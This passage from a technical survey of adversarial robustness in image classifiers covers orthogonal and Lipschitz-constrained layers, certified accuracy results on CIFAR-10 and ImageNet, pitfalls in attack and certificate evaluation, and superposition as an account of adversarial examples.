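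Lee and Chandrakasan had found a case in which pruning seemed to harm robustness only because the attack was flawed. When they pruned a network trained without weight decay, its accuracy fell by more than 25 percentage points under standard attacks but by less than 1 point under corrected ones. The standard attack often failed on the unpruned network because its margins were so large, and pruning removed this false robustness. Their networks were not adversarially trained, so the finding does not carry over directly to those of Feng and colleagues, but comparing pruned and unpruned networks under weak attacks is clearly risky.

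### Weight correlations in adversarial training

A related proposal, *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), treats each weight as a random variable spread around its trained value and considers how the variations of different weights are correlated. Orthonormality instead concerns the angles between the rows or columns of one fixed matrix. The paper derives a bound on a network's error on new images under attack, and lower correlation between weights is one of the factors that tighten this bound.

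Calculating the correlations directly takes too much computation, so Jin and colleagues estimate them from the activations that feed into a layer. They invert the covariance matrix of these activations and rescale the result to have ones on the diagonal. Their penalty is the sum of the squared entries, which is lowest when the activations are uncorrelated. They compute it for clean and attacked images, at the last layer only, and add it to adversarial training. The penalty makes each pass through the data about 20% slower.

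| Network and training | Dataset | AutoAttack, no penalty | AutoAttack, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| Wide residual network, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Wide residual network, TRADES with weight perturbation | CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| Wide residual network, one million generated images | CIFAR-10 | 61.0% | 61.4% |
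| Small vision transformer (DeiT-S) | Imagenette | 60.2% | 63.6% |

The attack budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and Imagenette is a ten-class part of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the gains are small and shrink or disappear when the training is already strong. Gains were often larger under PGD than under AutoAttack. For the ResNet-18, the penalty raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 52.77% to 55.11%, about twice the improvement under AutoAttack. With a penalty three times as strong, accuracy under PGD was 54.24%, still higher than with no penalty, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 46.5%, lower than with no penalty. The largest gain in the study, from 66.76% to 76.19% on SVHN in the ℓ2 norm, was measured only under PGD.

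The penalty seems to work by reducing overfitting. It lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on attacked training images from 62.33% to 61.50% but raised its accuracy on attacked test images, so the gap between the two fell from 9.56 percentage points to 6.39. This useful effect doesn't depend on how far any weight matrix stretches its input.

### Orthogonal class vectors and orthogonal features

Some methods with "orthogonal" in their names put no constraint on the hidden layers' weights. A classifier's last layer has one weight vector for each class, and the class whose vector best matches the image's features wins. Xu, Li and Yang (2021), in *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, make these class vectors perpendicular to each other and never train them. They build them by starting with a single number and repeatedly replacing a matrix M by

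[ M  −M ]
[ M   M ]

Six repetitions give a 64 × 64 matrix with perpendicular columns and entries of equal absolute value. For CIFAR-10, the class vectors are the first ten columns, scaled to length 10. The squared distance between any two of them is 200, close to the maximum of 222 for ten vectors of this length that are all equally far apart. The rest of the network learns to move each image's features towards the vector for its class.

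Xu and colleagues report that this gives good robustness after ordinary training on clean images, and more when they add adversarial examples to the training. Their attacks include FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, and the choice of attack matters a lot. If an image's features match its class vector, the correct class scores 100 and every other class scores 0. The cross-entropy loss is then practically zero, which can stall an attack that follows its gradient. AutoAttack includes a loss that avoids this problem, so its results are the most reliable.

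Ranasinghe, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Projection Loss*, apply the constraint to the features and leave all the weights free. Within each batch of training images, they add to the usual loss

(1 − s) + |d|

where s is the average cosine similarity between features of images in the same class, and d is the average for images in different classes. The cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, this brought the average features of different classes closer to perpendicular than cross-entropy alone did. Ranasinghe and colleagues also report better robustness to adversarial attacks.

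Perpendicular class vectors or features separate the classes near the network's output, but they don't restrict how the earlier layers produce that separation. A network could amplify a faint texture, like the one in the earlier cats and dogs example, until the two classes had perpendicular features. An attacker could still make the network mistake one class for the other with a small change to the image.

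## What do exactly orthogonal layers guarantee?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, but if the weights are exactly orthonormal, a short calculation does, separately for each image and against every attack within a certain distance. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers with such a proof. The budgets below are in the ℓ2 norm unless stated otherwise.

### The certificate

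Suppose that no layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant above 1. A change δ to the image then comes out of the first layer no longer than it went in, and the same is true of every later layer. If F(x) is the list of scores for an image x, this gives

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

Let Δ_c be the change in the score of the predicted class c, and Δ_k the change in the score of another class k. Together they satisfy Δ_c² + Δ_k² ≤ ‖δ‖². The gap between the two scores shrinks by Δ_k − Δ_c, which is largest when the attacker divides the change equally, lowering one score by ‖δ‖/√2 and raising the other by the same amount. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·‖δ‖. This gives the earlier guarantee for a Lipschitz constant of 1, that the prediction can't change as long as

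‖δ‖ < margin / √2

For example, suppose a network gives a picture the scores 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 0.45, so no change shorter than 0.318 can alter the answer. Research on CIFAR-10 usually reports certified accuracy for changes of length 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. These require margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so this picture is certified at 72/255 but not at 108/255. The calculation needs only the scores, so it takes no more computation than classifying the picture.

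A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a known Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

The proof works for any weights with singular values up to 1, so they don't have to be orthonormal. Orthonormality helps by making the bound tighter. According to *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually a loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but it becomes tight when orthogonal layers are combined with a suitable activation function, described below.

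### Keeping a dense layer orthogonal

Parseval networks use a penalty that pulls singular values towards 1 without guaranteeing that they get there. To make a layer exactly orthogonal, researchers usually let training adjust a matrix θ with no constraints and compute the layer's weights W from it. One such map uses the matrix exponential:

A = θ − θᵀ

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

Swapping the rows and columns of A changes its sign, so Aᵀ = −A. The transpose of W is therefore exp(−A), which is the inverse of exp(A), and WᵀW = I whatever the entries of θ. With two inputs and two outputs, A has a single free number a:

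A = [ 0  −a ]
    [ a   0 ]

W = [ cos a  −sin a ]
    [ sin a   cos a ]

This W rotates its input by the angle a. Gradient descent can change the angle freely without making W stretch its input. The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, also produces an orthogonal matrix from A, but uses a matrix inverse instead of an infinite series.

The exponential map can't produce orthogonal matrices that include a reflection, such as the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1. *LOT* (Xu, Li and Li, 2022) instead uses W = (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)·V, which can produce any orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained V. If a layer has different numbers of inputs and outputs, either its rows or its columns can be orthonormal, but not both. Such a layer still never lengthens a change in its input.

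### Why convolutions are harder

A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 pixels can be written as a matrix acting on the whole image, with 65,536 rows and as many columns. Most of its entries are zero, and the rest are copies of the kernel's weights. Making this matrix orthogonal directly would take a great deal of computation and would usually destroy the repeating pattern that makes it a convolution. Making only the kernel orthogonal takes little computation, but it does not guarantee that the whole layer is orthogonal, because neighbouring patches overlap.

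*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that if the image wraps around at its edges, a single-channel convolution preserves all lengths only when its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. A length-preserving convolution that does more than this has to mix several channels.

One solution is to use the Fourier transform, which describes an image by its frequencies instead of its pixels. A convolution that wraps around at the edges then becomes a separate small matrix for each frequency, acting only on the channels. If all these matrices preserve length, so does the convolution. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, construct each one as

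W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

with complex numbers in place of real ones. This matrix reverses the directions spanned by the columns of V and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. If V is the single column (1, 0), for example, W has −1 and 1 on its diagonal. V can have fewer columns than rows, which saves time and memory. Lai and colleagues call this a block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer, and their network BRONet.

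Fourier methods need complex arithmetic and a lot of computation for large images. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* instead builds ordinary kernels from small orthogonal pieces and reports that training on ImageNet takes only about 10% longer than with unconstrained convolutions.

### Training along the set of orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt avoids both the map from θ to W and the convolutions. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each update moves them to another orthogonal matrix. An ordinary gradient step, W − ηG, where G is the gradient of the loss and η the learning rate, would break orthogonality. Leaving aside the momentum terms of the optimiser, LipNeXt uses

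S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW)

W ← W · exp(−ηS)

S keeps only the part of the gradient that rotates W. Because Sᵀ = −S, the exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal too.

Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be slow, so when the entries of A = −ηS are small enough, Hu and colleagues replace exp(A) with I + A + ½A². They add further terms for larger steps. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, this approximation lengthens every vector by about one part in ten million. The errors always lengthen vectors, so 100,000 such steps would stretch a layer's output by about 1%. To prevent this build-up, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data, by computing the decomposition UΣVᵀ and dropping Σ.

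LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring pixels using shifts, the only operation that the single-channel theorem allows. It multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of the results by one pixel in each direction, and multiplies by the transpose of the matrix. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves lengths. The largest LipNeXt model has about 2 billion parameters, whereas BRONet has fewer than 100 million.

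### Gradients and activation functions

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each layer's weight matrix. If these matrices are orthogonal, the multiplications leave the gradient's length unchanged. If every layer multiplied that length by 0.9, only about 3% of it would remain after 32 layers, and the early layers would hardly learn.

ReLU undoes some of this benefit because it blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative. Many networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore use MaxMin, which groups the units in pairs and puts the larger value in each pair first. This only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient.

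The absolute value of a number x is a simple example. A layer with orthonormal columns can turn x into the pair (x, −x)/√2. MaxMin sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a final row of length one, (1, −1)/√2, gives exactly |x|. ReLU would instead set the negative value to zero, and the final row (1, 1)/√2 would give only |x|/2. This output has half the slope of the MaxMin output, and a classifier built this way would have half the margin.

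LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged, which can do everything MaxMin does. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that even ReLU networks can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 if they have skip connections, in which a layer adds its input to its output.

### Why the loss must reward margin

The certificate is valid for any trained network with orthogonal layers, but it may be too small to matter. In the two-feature example, the fragile classifier had orthonormal rows in both layers and a Lipschitz constant of 1, and an attacker could still fool it about half the time. Training has to produce large margins for the certificates to be useful.

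*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) built the required margin into the loss, and found that the resulting networks were smoother and their certificates much tighter. A later version by Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature t before computing the usual cross-entropy. With two classes and margin M, the loss is

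t · log( 1 + exp( −(M − m)/t ) )

Its slope shows how strongly training increases the margin. With no offset and a temperature of 0.01, the slope at a margin of 0.05 is −0.007, so training has almost stopped although the certified radius is only 0.035. With an offset of 0.4 and a temperature of 0.25, the slope at the same margin is −0.80. It shrinks to −0.08 at a margin of 1.0, so training concentrates on images that don't yet have a useful certificate.

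A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't give every image a large margin, so Lai and colleagues reduce the loss further for images whose margin is already large. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, their loss raised the median certified radius to 0.284, from 0.258 with cross-entropy. Larger offsets and temperatures improve certification at large budgets but lower clean accuracy.

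### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives results for CIFAR-10. AOL is Prach and Lampert's network. "Generated data" means that the training set also included images from a diffusion model, about 4 million of them for BRONet.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
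| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among the networks trained without generated data, AOL has the lowest clean accuracy but the best certified accuracy at 108/255, which illustrates the trade-off in choosing the loss. Generated data helped most at the largest budget, where it added 11.6 percentage points to the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt.

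LipNeXt trained separate ImageNet networks for perturbation budgets of 36/255 and 1. LiResNet is an earlier design that penalises the estimated Lipschitz constant during training.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Budget | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
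| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These budgets are small for such large images. In a 224 by 224 image with three colour values per pixel, an ℓ2 change of 1 spread evenly alters each value by only about 0.7/255. Even so, preparing LipNeXt for a budget of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered its clean accuracy by 16 points.

### Why more data helps

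*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that these networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) also finds that the leading methods tend to underfit. Larger networks should reduce underfitting, but one result shows a sign of overfitting. Without generated data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points.

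Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fit the training images robustly, but that this robustness carries over poorly to new images. They also constructed a problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn but a robust one is practically impossible. Each input is a list of numbers. All but the last are 1 or −1 at random, and the label is some fixed but arbitrary function of them. The last number is tiny, and its sign always equals the label.

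A classifier that reads only the last number is always right, but an attacker can erase that number. A robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function instead, and it can learn the function's value for a combination only by seeing that combination. For 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction uses 22 large numbers, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and on the rest no robust classifier can do better than guessing on average.

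The tiny number is a useful, non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Photographs are far less extreme, because similar pictures usually have the same label. But Prach and Lampert found that a network can classify CIFAR-10 images well from sets of directions that contain only a tiny share of the variation between images. A robust classifier can't use these directions, so it has to learn a harder task from the same images. Their finding fits Goh's point that many weak directions can together predict the label.

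In their experiments, robust accuracy depended mainly on the amount of data. Brau and colleagues summarise the CIFAR-10 result as a gain of about 5% in certified accuracy for each doubling of the training set. At that rate, further gains would soon require enormous datasets.

### Equal singular values or a bounded norm?

If orthogonal layers owe their robustness to a condition number of 1, they should do better than layers that only keep the largest singular value at or below 1. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) compares both types, trained with the same overall architecture, loss and optimiser for 24 hours on one processor. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 for the best of four network sizes.

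| Layer | Constraint | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | Orthogonal | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% |
| Cayley | Orthogonal | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% |
| LOT | Orthogonal | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% |
| SOC | Orthogonal | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| AOL | Lipschitz constant at most 1 | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% |
| SLL | Lipschitz constant at most 1 | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% |
| CPL | Lipschitz constant at most 1 | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |

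On CIFAR-10, the orthogonal layers average 63.4% and the others 63.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, both groups average 20.0%. The differences within each group are much larger, and Prach and colleagues attribute them mainly to skip connections, which are built into SOC, CPL and SLL. They also saw no sign that gradients vanished in the layers that can shrink their input.

Lai and colleagues later compared layers by swapping them into one larger architecture, trained with generated data. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, BRO layers reached 78.3%, the other orthogonal layers between 76.4% and 78.2%, and SLL layers, introduced in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), 76.8%. Ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their estimated Lipschitz constant reached 78.1%. Some of the orthogonal networks had fewer layers because of memory limits, so small differences here mean little. In tests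 on small convolutional networks, the non-orthogonal layers from *LipKernel* (2024) had better clean accuracy than orthogonal layers, and better robustness at the strictest Lipschitz bounds.

These comparisons can't fully isolate the effect of the condition number, because training brings the two types of layer closer together. Hu and colleagues note that AOL, CPL and SLL layers end up nearly orthogonal. In AOL, the reason is easy to see. It divides each column of a matrix P by the square root of

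Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ

which adds up the column's squared length and the size of its overlap with every other column. If the columns are perpendicular, the overlaps are zero and the result is exactly orthonormal. If they overlap, AOL shrinks them further, which wastes some of the margin that the loss rewards. Equal singular values may therefore be what training arrives at when it seeks large margins under a bounded norm. The certificate depends only on the bound.

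### Comparison with adversarial training

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Bartoldson and colleagues has about 74% robust accuracy and LipNeXt has 55.8% certified accuracy, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 74% is for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the 55.8% is for an ℓ2 budget of 108/255, or about 0.42. The ℓ∞ budget allows changes up to about four times as long in ℓ2, but it doesn't allow a change of 0.42 to a single pixel value, as the ℓ2 budget does. The 74% is also an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. If LipNeXt's certified accuracy was calculated correctly, no attack within its ℓ2 budget can reduce its accuracy below 55.8%.

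The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues, tested in the same norm, kept 82.48% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.25 and 70.90% at 0.5. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is lower, at 68.6% for a budget of 0.28 and 55.8% for 0.42, even though LipNeXt was trained with generated data and the ResNet-50 was not. LipNeXt may withstand attacks on more images than can be certified, so the difference in robustness may be smaller than the difference between these accuracies.

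Other methods certify ℓ∞ budgets directly, without orthogonal layers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports 65.08% certified accuracy and 79.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Any change within this budget has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.435, just over 108/255, so LipNeXt's certificates would cover the same attacks for slightly under 55.8% of the images. However, LipNeXt has much higher clean accuracy, and its certificates also cover changes concentrated in a few pixels.

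The best results of both approaches depend on generated images. According to Brau and colleagues, the model of Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million of them and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and scaling up the same method to reach human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations.

### Attention and numerical error

These certificates don't apply to standard transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer's attention layers replace each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, and the weights in that average depend on products of the items. Suppose the sequence is 0, 10 and −10, and the layer's learned weights are all 1. Raising the first number slightly gives 10 more weight than −10 in the average, and the first output changes 67 times as fast as the input. With 100 and −100, the factor is 6,667, and it grows without limit as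 the numbers do, so the layer has no global Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified against perturbations comparable in size to those certified for convolutional networks.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and correct code. SOC layers compute only the first terms of the infinite series for the matrix exponential, and LOT layers use an iterative approximation. Lai and colleagues found that this iteration does not produce an orthogonal layer when its starting matrix is ill-conditioned, even at high numerical precision. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers to save time, so its guarantee depends on the rounding errors in the whole calculation.

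Small errors matter because they can multiply across layers. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) test the layers in their software library, *Orthogonium*, by checking that singular values match their target to within a tolerance of 0.0001 to 0.005. If each of 32 layers had a largest singular value of 1.005, the network's Lipschitz constant could be as high as 1.17, and certificates that assume a constant of 1 would be up to 17% too large. Using their tests, they also found that a published activation function lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. Ten layers of it could amplify a change by a factor of up to 32.

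Methods that estimate the spectral norm have a related problem. The usual algorithm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray checked the published code for one such method. The code certified a model as robust to perturbations of size up to 1.58 on 98.42% of the MNIST test images, but attacks within that limit succeeded on more images than the certificates allowed.

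## Does the way features are packed into a layer connect the two explanations?

A layer with orthonormal weights can't lengthen a change to its input, but it can still mix up the input's features. This happens in superposition, when a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The directions for different features then have to overlap, so activating some features partly activates others, which is called interference. Interference depends on both the data, which determine the features worth representing, and the weights, which determine how the layer arranges them.

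### How small activations add up

Suppose that a layer represents each feature i as a direction vᵢ of length one, and that an input activates the feature by an amount aᵢ. The layer's output h is the sum of aᵢ·vᵢ over all features. Later layers can read feature j by projecting h onto its direction, which gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the true activation of feature j, and the sum is interference. If all the directions were perpendicular, the sum would be zero.

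For example, suppose 50 other features each overlap feature j with a cosine of 0.2. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the reading of feature j, as if the feature were fully present. The change has an ℓ2 length of only 0.71. Random changes of the same size typically shift the reading by about 0.14, because most of them cancel.

Few features are active at once in ordinary inputs, so a network can learn a negative bias that removes small false readings. With a bias of −0.4 followed by ReLU, two fully active features out of the 50 cause no false reading, but the attack still causes a false reading of 0.6. The next layer takes these false readings as input, and the attacker can exploit the overlaps in that layer too.

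### Changing superposition in toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked interference between features to adversarial examples, using small networks that compress and reconstruct a list of features. Each reconstructed feature depends only on its own input unless there is superposition, which makes it depend slightly on many other inputs too. An attacker can exploit all of these dependencies at once. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable.

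Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them with the same matrix W:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

There are no class labels to change, so the attack is designed to increase the reconstruction error. It takes one gradient step from a slightly randomised input, with the perturbation's ℓ2 norm limited to 10% of the average input norm.

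Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero in a given input. When features are rarely active together, interference seldom causes errors, so the network learns to represent more of them in the same number of dimensions. They measured superposition as features per dimension, the sum of the squared weights in W divided by the 20 dimensions. Each represented feature has a column of length about 1 in W, so the sum is roughly the number of represented features.

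Across 30 networks whose features were active between 10% and 100% of the time, vulnerability rose with superposition. When Gorton and Lewis used the attack from the 2022 study, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. Under their own attack, vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, probably because an active feature then pushes its partner's reading below zero, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

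Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make networks with sparser inputs look more robust, because fewer of their ReLU units are active, so superposition may have a larger effect than measured.

They also tested whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs lowered both vulnerability and features per dimension at a given sparsity. In two networks they compared in detail, mean interference was about twice as high in the non-robust one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their features per dimension would predict, so the amount of superposition can't be the only factor.

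Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that features per dimension has a weakness as a measure, because it depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling W quadruples it. In the toy models, training fixes the scale because W both encodes and decodes, so doubling it would make the reconstructions far too large. In a ReLU classifier, nothing fixes the scale of a single layer, so the measure is as arbitrary there as the layer's κ.

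Even in the toy models, lower interference doesn't necessarily mean that the features have moved apart. Gorton and Lewis measure interference as the dot product of two columns, which depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them. Shortening every column by 30% would roughly halve the interference without changing any angle. They found that robust and non-robust networks trained at the same sparsity arranged their features in very similar patterns.

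### Why good conditioning leaves interference

Orthonormal weights do not prevent feature directions from overlapping in these networks. The feature directions are the columns of W, which has more columns than rows, so only its rows can be orthonormal.

Take a 20-by-100 matrix with orthonormal rows, which has κ = 1, and suppose that its columns have equal lengths. The squared weights add up to 20, so each column has a squared length of 0.2. The entries of WᵀW are the products of pairs of columns, and their squares also add up to 20. The 100 diagonal entries account for 100 × 0.2² = 4 of this, leaving 16 for the other 9,900 entries. The mean squared cosine between two different columns is therefore

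16 / (9,900 × 0.2²) = 0.0404

and the root-mean-square cosine is about 0.20. For n columns in m dimensions, it is √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

Good conditioning minimizes the average overlap between columns but can't remove it. For 100 equal-length columns in 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between columns can't be lower than about 0.20. If the columns occupied only 10 of those dimensions, it would be at least 0.30.

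The remaining overlap is enough for an attack. Suppose the network reads each feature with its own column, as the toy models do. Changing a feature by ε moves its reading by 0.2ε. An attacker who leaves that feature alone and spreads a change of the same ℓ2 size over the other 99 can move the reading by 0.4ε, twice as far. The certificate for orthonormal layers is still valid, because the layer doesn't lengthen any change, but each feature's own signal is a fifth of its original size, which makes a large margin harder to achieve.

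A square orthogonal matrix preserves every angle between features, so they overlap just as much in its output as in its input.

κ also doesn't determine which features interfere. Stevinson and colleagues compare two networks that each represent three classes in two dimensions. In both networks, class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), but class 3 has (1, 1)/√2 in the first and (1, −1)/√2 in the second. Both sets of directions have a κ of about 1.41. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged in the first network but strongly lowers it in the second. A perturbation with the same ℓ2 norm can move the gap between the scores of classes 1 and 2 about 41% further in the second network.

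### Predicting attacks and transfer

In Stevinson and colleagues' main toy experiment, each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses this list into fewer dimensions than there are classes and computes the class scores. An attack counts only if it changes the network's answer without changing which class has the most evidence.

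If W is the compressing matrix and u_a and u_b are the directions with which the network reads classes a and b, the best ℓ2 attack from a to b is proportional to

Wᵀ(u_b − u_a)

The changes PGD found had a cosine similarity with this prediction of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. But the formula is the gradient of the gap between two scores. It holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, so the match doesn't show that overlap causes the vulnerability.

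Varying the compression gives better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. More classes also make the task harder, but this can't explain the whole fall, because a network with five dimensions kept 87.2% robust accuracy on ten classes.

The experiments also suggest why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the weights differ but the angles between directions are the same, and Stevinson and colleagues prove that the two networks then have the same best attacks. Whether networks learn matching arrangements depends on the data. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks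 transferred. When classes appeared in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When a circular pattern linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

This account offers an answer to one difficulty with the weight-based explanation. Separately trained networks have different weight matrices, but correlations in the data can lead those matrices to respond to the same input directions. The account also changes what it means for a feature to be non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues treat robustness as a property of the feature, the data and the permitted changes, whereas for Stevinson and colleagues the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps.

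Interference alone doesn't easily explain the accuracy of networks trained on relabelled images. An attacker can produce a false "cat" reading using features unrelated to cats, but learning those features wouldn't help a new network recognise real cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain combinations of features that are useful in their own right, but they did not test this.

### Which features adversarial training drops

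Adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy models, but Gorton and Lewis did not establish how. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes networks drop their non-robust features, leaving fewer features to pack into the same space.

Elimadi used the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and decided in advance which features would be non-robust. The data-generating code multiplies 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and the other 70, the non-robust ones, by 0.2. This follows Li and Li's model, in which non-robust features are weak but numerous. A feature counts as dropped if its column in W is shorter than 0.01.

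At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The network with ordinary training dropped no features at the two highest levels, where features were active 12% and 10% of the time.

The match is exact, but the design makes it likely. When features are active 10% of the time, the attacker's budget is roughly 0.95, while a weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so the budget is several times what the attacker needs to erase or fake one. A strong feature is at least 5.4 when active, so the same budget changes it by less than a fifth. The loss is also a squared error, so failing to reconstruct a weak feature adds about 1/900 as much to the loss as failing to reconstruct a strong one.

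The weak features are also not useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, because the task has no labels for them to predict. Each feature matters only for its own reconstruction. In Li and Li's model, by contrast, the weak features together are enough to classify the images, and dropping them forces the network to learn something else.

Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels from the range where adversarially trained networks drop more features than ordinary ones. Outside this range, both kinds of network drop most features or keep them all. The result shows how adversarial training can reduce superposition, but not that it always does. It also means that the reduction in superposition Gorton and Lewis found may be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause, if the network becomes robust because it stops using fragile features.

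### Superposition in image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions and reconstruct a layer's activations for each input from a few of them. They trained the autoencoders on four stages of ResNet18 ImageNet classifiers. Other researchers had trained these classifiers either normally or adversarially, with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5 for the adversarial training. With the same number of directions per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

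Gorton and Lewis take this lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition, because overlapping features should be harder to separate. They say they know of no other change that would lower the error. But the error could also be lower because a robust network's activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap. Reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition and isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

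Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's directions. In the last stage, PGD raised the average number from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. An attack that works through many small activations would produce such an increase. But the increase could also arise because attacked images produce activations unlike those the autoencoder was trained on.

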